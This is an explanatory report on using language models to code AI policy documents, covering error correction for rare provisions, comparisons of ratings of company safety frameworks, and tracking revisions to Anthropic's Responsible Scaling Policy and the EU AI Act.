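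The models had a similar difficulty. In one test, GPT-5-mini extracted the rules, and a second step checked and repaired them. The model identified almost the same passages as the humans, scoring 0.98 out of 1, but it named at least one of the same actors only 66 percent of the time. Similarity to the human answers was 0.56 for what the rule requires and 0.43 for its conditions. It was 0.93 for exceptions, perhaps because most rules have none and two blanks count as a match. Across the full set of documents, average similarity over all the fields was between 0.24 and 0.30. The abstract's claim that the rules closely match human ones is therefore more accurate for finding passages than for filling in the fields.

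Datla and colleagues report recurrent errors, including softened or missing qualifiers and blurred distinctions between "may," "should" and "shall." These errors affect the fields that record how strong a commitment is. A team with little time for human checking should check verb strength and exceptions before topics or dates.

### How 5 percent becomes 14 percent

Even a fairly accurate model can badly overstate how common a rare provision is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI laws (5 percent) protect whistleblowers. A model tags 90 percent of the laws that do (its sensitivity) and leaves the tag off 90 percent of the laws that don't (its specificity). It would tag 45 laws correctly and 95 incorrectly, so 14 percent of the laws would appear to protect whistleblowers.

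| | Laws | Tagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| With whistleblower protection | 50 | 45 |
| Without it | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

The model tags 14 percent of the laws as having the protection, almost three times the true share, and two thirds of those tags are wrong. The share of wrong tags rises as the provision gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if only one item in 1,000 violates a platform's rules, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the detections false.

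If researchers know the two error rates, they can recover the true share with a formula called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives as:

Corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5 percent.

Corrections based on human review can change a model's results substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a model to 2,977 British police incident logs. The model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of them, and the correction reduced that figure to 5.0 percent.

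The formula needs good estimates of the error rates, especially specificity when a provision is rare. If the model's specificity were estimated at 88 percent, the corrected share would be 2.6 percent. At 92 percent, it would be 7.3 percent. If the model correctly coded 90 of 100 laws without whistleblower protection, its specificity would probably be between 84 and 96 percent, so the corrected share could be anything from zero to about 12 percent. Estimating specificity to within two percentage points would require checking about 900 such laws, nearly the whole collection.

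At the lower end of that range, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. It also notes that the correction assumes the same error rates throughout the collection. Error rates clearly differ between topics. Claude tagged governance failure too often, but it tagged none of the 684 federal documents with AI welfare, so its false positive rate for that topic must be close to zero there. A project with 24 risks needs separate error rates for each.

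The result also depends on which human codes are treated as correct. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to classify Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the model labeled 23.3 percent of them educational. Correcting against the agreed human codes lowered the share to 19.5 percent. Using the first annotator's codes instead gave 12.7 percent, and using the second's gave 24.0 percent.

### Combining model codes with a random expert sample

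Researchers usually want to explain differences between documents as well as count documents, and a single correction for the whole collection isn't enough to explain differences. If a model falsely tags whistleblower protections in long laws more often than in short ones, long laws will appear to protect whistleblowers better. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study whose model codes were 90 percent accurate. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time, instead of 95 percent.

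Their solution, design-based supervised learning, has experts code a random sample of the documents that the model has already coded. Each difference between expert and model then stands in for similar differences among the unchecked documents. Suppose experts code 200 of the 1,000 laws. Each law had a one in five chance of selection, so each difference counts five times:

| Laws | Number | Value for each law | Sum |
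|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, tagged | 112 | 1 | 112 |
| Unchecked, not tagged | 688 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked, tag confirmed | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Checked, tag rejected | 19 | 1 − 5 = −4 | −76 |
| Checked, tag missing | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Checked, absence confirmed | 171 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 50 |

The total is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. A value of −4 makes no sense for a single law, but the values are correct on average, and researchers can use them in a regression in place of the model's codes.

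This table shows the simplest version, which has a margin of error of about four percentage points because the model is so inaccurate. The 200 expert codes alone would give a margin of about three points, so adding the raw model codes makes the estimate less precise. Egami and colleagues therefore first train a statistical model to predict the expert's code from the language model's code and other features of the document, then correct that prediction instead of the raw code. The estimate stays valid even if the language model is badly biased, and it gets more precise as the language model improves.

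The guarantee holds only if researchers choose the documents to check at random, with known probabilities, and give every document some chance of selection. They may check tagged documents at a higher rate, as long as they adjust the weights. Spot-checks of codes that look suspicious can improve a prompt, but they don't meet these conditions, so they can't support the correction.

Egami and colleagues also treat the expert's code as correct. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) relax this assumption for projects in which ordinary coders read the sample and a senior reader settles only some of the cases. Their method adds a second correction for differences between the coders' answers and the senior reader's. In their experiments, it reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the settled cases. The senior reader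 must also check some documents on which the coders agreed, to find mistakes they share.

### Shared errors and changing models

Taking the majority answer from several models may not correct one model's mistakes, because models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed substantially even when both were wrong, particularly if they came from the same company or were both accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies also share some of their confident errors.

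This limits how far a team can rely on Nakamura and colleagues' idea of using disagreement between models to find difficult texts. Disagreement is a good reason to read a text, but a team that reads only the texts on which models disagree will miss errors that all the models make. The team therefore also has to check some texts chosen at random.

Replacing the model can change the data even if no document has changed. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with the consensus of two expert reviewers on ten incidents. When asked for an incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Given the same incident three times, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for the least consistent model.

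The team then had Opus 4.6 propose clearer instructions for the risk levels. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human reviewers' agreement on all five classifications. This result probably overstates the model's performance, because the team developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, and a model's own wording may be especially easy for it to apply. The team plans to keep a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

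It also plans to reclassify every incident with the new model. This is the right approach, because a chart that mixed codes from the old and new models could show a trend caused only by the switch. Projects should record the exact model version and prompt used for each code, and rerun the human check after changing either.

Error rates can also differ by language within a collection. Saeri and colleagues built their pipeline for English, so a fluent reader searched the seven Chinese documents by hand. But 26 of the 200 companies are headquartered in China, and the website search used English keywords, which could have missed Chinese pages about AI risk. A project that uses a model to code text in several languages needs a human-coded sample in each language.

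Finally, a model may have to code a policy written by its own developer, as when Claude codes Anthropic's safety framework. The two largest projects here mostly avoided this conflict of interest. AGORA's documents come mainly from governments, and Saeri and colleagues' sample of listed companies leaves out several leading developers. A team comparing frontier safety frameworks can't avoid the conflict so easily, but the team could remove company names from the texts, use models from at least two developers, and compare each model's codes with human codes to see whether the model is more lenient toward its own developer.

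## Scoring company safety frameworks

Turning codes for frontier safety frameworks into a rating requires further value judgments. Several organizations have rated largely the same dozen documents, and their results differ.

### Nine elements, present or absent

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the documents without scoring them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, looked for nine elements in the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one:

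| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that require new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

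Three of the elements appear in all twelve frameworks, so they can't distinguish between the companies. The others distinguish between them only crudely. Amazon and xAI both count as having security for model weights, but Amazon describes its measures over nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards, while xAI writes only that it has implemented "appropriate information security standards." The counts don't reflect such differences, though readers can see them in the passages METR quotes from the policies.

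### A rubric without an overall grade

A year earlier, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had proposed a way to judge quality. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Their rubric has seven criteria, and 21 indicators help graders apply them:

| Criterion | Question | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework, if followed, keep risks acceptable? | 3 |
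| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | 4 |
| Feasibility | How difficult are the commitments to meet? | 3 |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | 4 |
| Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have resources and autonomy? | 2 |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework and its implementation? | 2 |

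Each criterion gets a grade from A to F, including E, based on how fully the framework satisfies it, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A grade of C means the effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes," and a D means it is "not commensurate."

A coder can't answer several of these questions from a framework's text, such as whether the company spends enough on safety or rewards staff for following the rules. Alaga and colleagues therefore suggest three ways to collect grades: surveys of experts, audits with access to confidential information, and Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Their paper grades only invented frameworks.

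"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" lists six limitations of its rubric. The rubric can identify a weakness without showing how to fix it, and its abstract criteria may lead to inconsistent grades. Few people have the expertise to apply it. The criteria are probably incomplete, neighboring grades are hard to tell apart, and all seven criteria have the same weight.

Because of the last problem, Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else wouldn't deserve praise, but its average would be between a B and a C. They expect readers to average the grades anyway, so they suggest a possible formula that multiplies the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight:

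Overall = (weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the scores penalizes a very low score in any category. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because doubling one doubles every company's total. To make effectiveness count for more, a rater would have to use the weights as exponents.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores the same twelve companies that METR had compared. Its 65 criteria cover four dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them through security and safeguards, and governing the process.

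Each criterion has a checklist. One, for example, asks whether the company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every type of risk. The scorer then chooses one of seven values. The criterion on external audits shows how the scale works:

| Score | Meaning | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Google DeepMind: possible use of outside expertise, no audit |
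| 25% | Partially addressed | Cohere: outside security testing |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps | OpenAI: outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of adherence to the framework |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps | Anthropic: a roughly annual outside review of procedures |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive | G42: an annual external audit of compliance |
| 100% | Highest possible standard | No company scored this high |

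The steps between scores are smallest at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues wanted to separate a complete omission from a brief mention. They concede that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed isn't always clear. Choosing one over the other changes the score by 25 points, so some of the least certain decisions affect the score most.

Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. One purpose of a framework is to specify a company's response before a danger appears, and outsiders can't examine a response that the company has left open. The deduction isn't fixed, however, and seems uneven. On halting development when safeguards are inadequate, Stelling and colleagues give xAI 50 percent for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system," which they call heavily hedged. OpenAI gets the same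 score for committing to "halt further development" at critical capability levels. METR doesn't list xAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. A separate code for verb strength would show readers how much the hedging lowered the score.

One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the reviewers did not score the frameworks independently, the process provides no measure of intercoder reliability. But the team publishes the supporting quotations and its reasoning for each score, so a company can check the basis for any score it disputes. This commentary runs to more than 100,000 words and also suggests improvements.

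### What the twelve frameworks scored

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
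| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Scores on individual criteria are often more informative than the totals. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None scored above 10 percent on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, but ten scored at least 50 percent on defining how they decide whether a model may go ahead.

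The last row shows a hypothetical company that matches the highest score any company earned on each criterion. This company would score 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could improve substantially by adopting each other's best practices.

That is plausible, but 54 percent may be somewhat too high. Taking the best of twelve scores favors those that are too high by mistake. Companies with less dangerous models may also find some promises easier to make, because they face less pressure to carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the team considers leading developers.

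G42 is one of those outside companies, and the paper discloses that SaferAI helped write its framework. G42 came third overall. It scored 90 percent for having a management risk committee, where no other company scored above 25, and this also raises the combined score. People who helped draft a document know what it is meant to say, and the document may use the same concepts as their criteria.

The scores for external audits show why a scorer with no connection to G42 would have been useful. Anthropic's score of 75 percent reflects its statement that outside reviews cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." G42 scored 90 percent for audits that "verify compliance with the Framework," which sounds like much the same limit. On the separate criterion for internal audits, the team gave G42 25 percent, objecting that verifying compliance doesn't establish whether safeguards work.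 G42 also promises to seek outside advice on its assessments, which could partly explain its higher score for external audits.

The table also depends on which documents the team rated. Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions. Stelling and colleagues leave out six other companies, including Mistral, that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but hadn't done so. Scoring each of them zero would lower the median from 18 to 13.5 percent.

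### Adding up the scores

Suppose a rating has three criteria: testing models for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards, and giving someone the authority to stop a release. Company A scores 80, 80 and 0. Company B scores 50 on each.

| Method | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53.3 | 50 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 50 | B |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0 | 50 | B |

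Company A ranks first on the mean because its high scores offset its zero. A rater could reverse that result without changing methods by giving the third criterion more than 37.5 percent of the weight.

The right way to combine scores depends on whether one practice can substitute for another. If tests reveal a danger but nobody can stop the release, good testing doesn't help much, which is an argument for taking the minimum score. If a company can either evaluate its models well itself or have outsiders do it, the higher score matters. Stelling and colleagues take the maximum for some criteria for this reason. For most others they use a weighted mean, which assumes that a gain on one component can offset an equally weighted loss on any other.

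The method of combining the four dimension scores determines which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point on the mean, but OpenAI leads by 28 to 21 on the lowest dimension score and by 33.0 to 32.4 on the geometric mean. Ranking by the lowest score would also move xAI from eighth place to a tie with Cohere for last, because xAI scored only 5 percent on risk treatment.

Scoring a company by its minimum ignores any improvement outside its weakest area, and one scoring error can decide the result. Applied to the 65 individual criteria, the minimum would give all twelve companies zero, because each scored zero on the criterion for not interfering with outside evaluators. Raters who use the minimum should apply it to broad dimensions or to a short list of essential practices.

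Weights can also decide a close ranking. Meta leads Google DeepMind by less than one point when each dimension counts for a quarter. If risk treatment counted for 40 percent and the other three dimensions for 20 percent each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8 to 21.0. Two changes in scoring could also roughly erase Meta's lead, since moving from 25 to 50 percent on a criterion of average weight changes a company's total by about 0.4 points.

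Even with equal weights, the dimensions don't influence the ranking equally. Governance scores range from 7 to 49 percent, but risk analysis scores range only from 5 to 28 percent, so a company's governance score can affect its rank much more.

Some comparisons don't depend on how the four dimensions are weighted. OpenAI scored higher than nine of the other eleven companies on every dimension, so no reweighting could put any of those nine ahead of it. Anthropic also scored higher than G42 on every dimension. A rating project could publish these results separately and report a range of possible ranks for everyone else. Dür and colleagues did a similar check for trade agreements, comparing their simple index with measures that used different weights.

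### A benchmark from aviation and nuclear power

A score of 34 percent means 34 percent of a deliberately ambitious standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk management framework that three of them had helped write. The framework adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this standard, a company should state how probable and how severe a harm it will accept, such as a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. It should then set measurable thresholds for its models' capabilities and safeguards, and explain why these keep the risk within the level it accepts.

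No company states both a level of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI comes closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't give an acceptable probability, so it scored 10 percent on this criterion.

The comparison with older industries is easy to criticize because airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and have long records of failures to draw on. AI developers don't have comparable data on how often a model would help someone build a weapon. A company that published a precise probability today might be guessing, and its framework could score higher for doing so.

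Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. They defend the standard by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect similar assurance from frameworks. They also argue that some AI harms could be irreversible, which would leave little chance to learn from accidents.

The results suggest that the criticism applies more to some dimensions than to others. A framework that combined the best practices would score 75 percent on governance, where the median is 20 percent. Companies know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an audit, but most frameworks don't commit them to doing so. The same framework would score only 39 percent on risk analysis, so the methods may not exist yet. Averaging the two dimensions therefore mixes commitments that companies have chosen not to make with ones that perhaps nobody can fulfill.

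Borrowed standards have a different limit under Alaga and colleagues' definition of credibility, which is whether the framework would keep risks acceptable. Current best practice may not achieve that. The ideal framework might, for instance, rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. A framework could meet all 65 of SaferAI's criteria and still not keep risks acceptable.

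### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, also rates AI companies on safety. According to Stelling and colleagues, it gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Their own assessment gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 21 percent. Google DeepMind's two scores are almost the same, but this is a coincidence because the percentages measure different things.

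Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They read only the frameworks, while other ratings also consider evidence such as safety research and model cards (documents companies publish about individual models). Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release than Google DeepMind's, which relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary."

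A third rating provides a test of this explanation. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and covers much more than frameworks, including safety benchmarks, military use and whistleblower protection. Seven experts read the evidence and give letter grades for whole domains, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. Not every expert grades every domain. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades.

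One of the six domains, Safety Frameworks, is much closer in scope to SaferAI's assessment. It uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but the institute's own experts do the grading. If scope were the whole explanation, Meta should do about as well as Google DeepMind there. It didn't in either of the last two editions:

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
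|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, broader safety practices | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025, Safety Frameworks | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, Safety Frameworks | C | C- |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, overall | C (2.01 points) | D+ (1.32 points) |

The December grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The experts probably reviewed largely the same two frameworks as SaferAI's researchers, yet they graded Google DeepMind a full letter ahead of Meta, so differences in weighting and judgment must explain part of the disagreement. The experts may have given more weight to risk treatment, where Google DeepMind also beat Meta in SaferAI's scores, or they may have been influenced by what they knew of each company's research. Outsiders can't check either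 explanation because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

By July, the gap had shrunk to one step. Both companies had updated their frameworks, so the gap may have shrunk because the documents changed, because the experts changed their minds, or both. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, so SaferAI's ranking of the companies may have changed too.

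Experts' discretion can also affect grades at the bottom of the index's scale. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published framework, and the Future of Life Institute uses the same words to explain all three ratings, saying each "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment." Yet in the Safety Frameworks domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- and DeepSeek received an F. The experts may have had good reasons for the difference, but a fixed rule for missing documents would have made those reasons visible.

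Some indicators measure a company's relationship to the raters or to a particular cause. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine did. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers who oppose the ban have reason to want that indicator removed or its scoring reversed.

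Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 points, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Points are therefore better for comparing companies or editions.

### Do wordy documents score better?

A rating based on documents may reward companies for writing more, whether or not they manage risks well. SaferAI's scale is open to this objection because the descriptions of its higher levels refer to "substantial detail" and "comprehensive detail." Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn a high score by setting a clear capability threshold that is far too high to prevent harm.

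They reply that a framework exists to let outsiders hold a company to account, so companies should publicly document the practices in the criteria. A company may have excellent internal controls that it never mentions, but outsiders can't rely on those. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They recognize that companies may also fail to follow their own frameworks.

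The team made two choices that limit the advantage of length. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, which could favor large companies that publish a lot. The new assessment covers only frameworks. The penalty for discretionary wording should also keep pages of possible measures from scoring as high as a short, firm promise. Amazon's scores are consistent with these limits. Its long description of security measures earned 74 percent on that subject, the highest of any company, but its overall score was only 18 percent.

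The defense is weaker for criteria about attitudes. xAI scored 50 percent on whether leadership sets the right tone, partly for the sentence "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models." Any company could add such a sentence without changing its practices. Dropping these criteria, or accepting only statements an outsider could check, would make the total harder to raise with words alone. Raters could also publish each framework's word count beside its score, so readers could see how closely the two are related.

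The Future of Life Institute's broader evidence has the same problem, because most of it also comes from what companies choose to disclose. The institute admits that it can't easily tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just reports its practices poorly.

However, making detailed promises may be getting riskier for companies. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A precise commitment would raise a company's score but also make a violation easier to prove, so companies that fear the fine more than a poor rating have a reason to write "may" instead of "will."

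## Tracking revisions to policies and laws

A company can also change "will" to "may" in a framework it has already published. Researchers can detect the change only if they have kept the earlier text.

### Archives and dates

A tracking project should save every version of a document with its web address and the date of retrieval, because a company can overwrite a web page at any time. Open Terms Archive, a public project, does this for the terms of online services by regularly downloading each document and publishing the differences between versions. The record shows which words changed, but someone still has to code how the change affected the commitment.

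Anthropic's online archive of its Responsible Scaling Policy includes redlines, copies that mark every insertion and deletion, for most of the recent revisions. Version 3.0 has no redline, which makes it the hardest revision to check, and it is also the biggest. The company calls it a "comprehensive rewrite." Software that checks the archive page for changes can also report a policy revision when there was none. Anthropic last updated the page on 2 December 2026, but the policy had not changed since 8 July.

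Each version needs separate dates for when it was published, took effect and was replaced. For example, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules for customers on 8 October that took effect on 12 November, and the old rules applied in between. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the tracker's entry for the company's safety framework, has only a "proposed" date in September 2023 and an "enacted" date in October 2024, which are the effective dates of versions 1.0 and 2.0. A user would conclude that version 1.0 was a proposal, although it was in force for 13 months.

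### Enacted, in force and applicable

The EU's AI Act shows why laws need more date fields. The act was signed on 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later. In 2026, the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

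| Provision | In force since | Originally due to apply | Now applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on nudification apps | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement came six days before the hiring duties would have applied. On 3 August 2026, those duties had been in force for two years, but nobody had to comply with them yet. A researcher who measured their effect on hiring software from the date of entry into force would start more than three years too early.

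The original date should stay in the data too, because some companies probably prepared for August 2026. A single code can't sensibly describe the whole amendment, which delayed some duties and created a new prohibition, so coders have to record the change to each provision, with "postponed" as a separate answer.

A dataset also needs its own date. Schwab and colleagues deposit versioned snapshots of theirs. A snapshot taken a week before their paper's cut-off date of 30 July 2026 would have given the old dates for high-risk systems, which were still correct at the time.

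### Matching provisions between versions

Coders compare two versions by splitting each into provisions and matching those with the same actor, action and trigger. Section numbers are unreliable for matching because rules can move between sections. In its 2026 usage policy, for example, Anthropic gathered rules on deceptive campaigns from its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation into one new section. Software that compared the policies section by section would report several deletions and one addition, even though the company had already prohibited the conduct.

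Coders then give each provision one of these codes:

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Stronger | The actor must do more in some cases and less in none |
| Weaker | The actor must do less in some cases and more in none |
| Mixed | The actor must do more in some cases and less in others |
| Clarified | The words differ, but every test case has the same result |
| Moved | The same duty is now in another section or document |
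| Removed | A completed search found no counterpart to the old provision |
| Added | A completed search found no counterpart to the new provision |

It is safer to code each version's verb strength, trigger, exceptions and the other fields first, then derive the change from the differences. Ideally, coders shouldn't know which version is newer, since someone who has read that a company weakened its policy may look for weaker wording in the newer one.

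When a commitment is coded as "removed", the coding also needs to record why. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former safety goals with their original wording. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its public bug bounty. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and took it off the current list on 19 October. A coder who compared only successive versions of the current list could mistake a goal that Anthropic says it met for one it abandoned.

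### Four commitments in Anthropic's policy

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025 and version 3.0 in February 2026. The older version relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The table compares four commitments from Anthropic's version 2.2 with Anthropic's version 3.0:

| Commitment | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Code |
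|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "We will pause training" until ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match | Weaker |
| Risk from misaligned models | Once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, explain how risks were reduced to acceptable levels | Publish an overall risk assessment every 3 to 6 months, whether or not the risk is acceptable | Mixed |
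| Security against theft by states | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic itself promises research projects and monitoring | Weaker |
| Government notice | Notify a US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No counterpart | Removed |

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a footnote let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. The footnote was separate from the sentence containing the pause commitment, so a coder who read only that sentence would record no exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the footnote an "escape clause" and report that it covered only an "extreme emergency" in version 1.0 before Anthropic broadened it in version 2.0. Anthropic's change log for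 version 2.0 describes many revisions but omits this one, so a coder relying on the log would date the weakening of the pause commitment to February 2026 and miss an earlier step in October 2024.

The pause sentence had also lost much of its effect by the time Anthropic dropped it, because Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The more important commitment it removed was a general pledge in the executive summary of version 2.2 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A project that discards introductions and summaries before coding would have missed this pledge.

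Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also says that its capability thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than expected and that governments had acted slowly. It adds that one company may be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that calls the "SL5" security standard "currently not possible." The report is weaker evidence than it looks for the third row of the table, because Williams and Freund equate the security standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation with SL4, one level lower.

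On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold (second row). The timing is consistent with the company's explanation that the threshold was too ambiguous, and also with a wish to avoid the duty attached to it. Comparing the texts can't settle which reason mattered more.

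Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first, then came to view it more favorably. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. But they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. A codebook could capture this with a field for whether a change affects current or future duties.

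Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Williams and Freund's review mentions the missing government-notice provision. The provision is small, but Stelling and colleagues cited it when they gave Anthropic 90 percent for sharing information. Coders should search the company's other documents before coding it as "removed," because Anthropic now addresses some legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

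### Four more versions in five months

Version 3.0 lasted 37 days. The revisions that followed went in both directions:

- In version 3.2, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. Previously, the company only had to consult the trust.
- Version 3.0 promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version.
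- Version 3.4 also commits Anthropic to disclosing every redaction in the public reports.

Under version 2.2, most staff received only summaries of the equivalent reports. Version 3.4 therefore gives staff more access than version 2.2 but less than version 3.0. Projects should code each consecutive pair of versions, because comparing only the first and last would miss the drop in access after version 3.0.

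Coders also shouldn't adopt a company's own label for a change. Anthropic described its new definition of automated AI research in version 3.1 as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy's substance, but the policy's change log refers to "some substantive changes." Anthropic revised the definition again in version 3.4.

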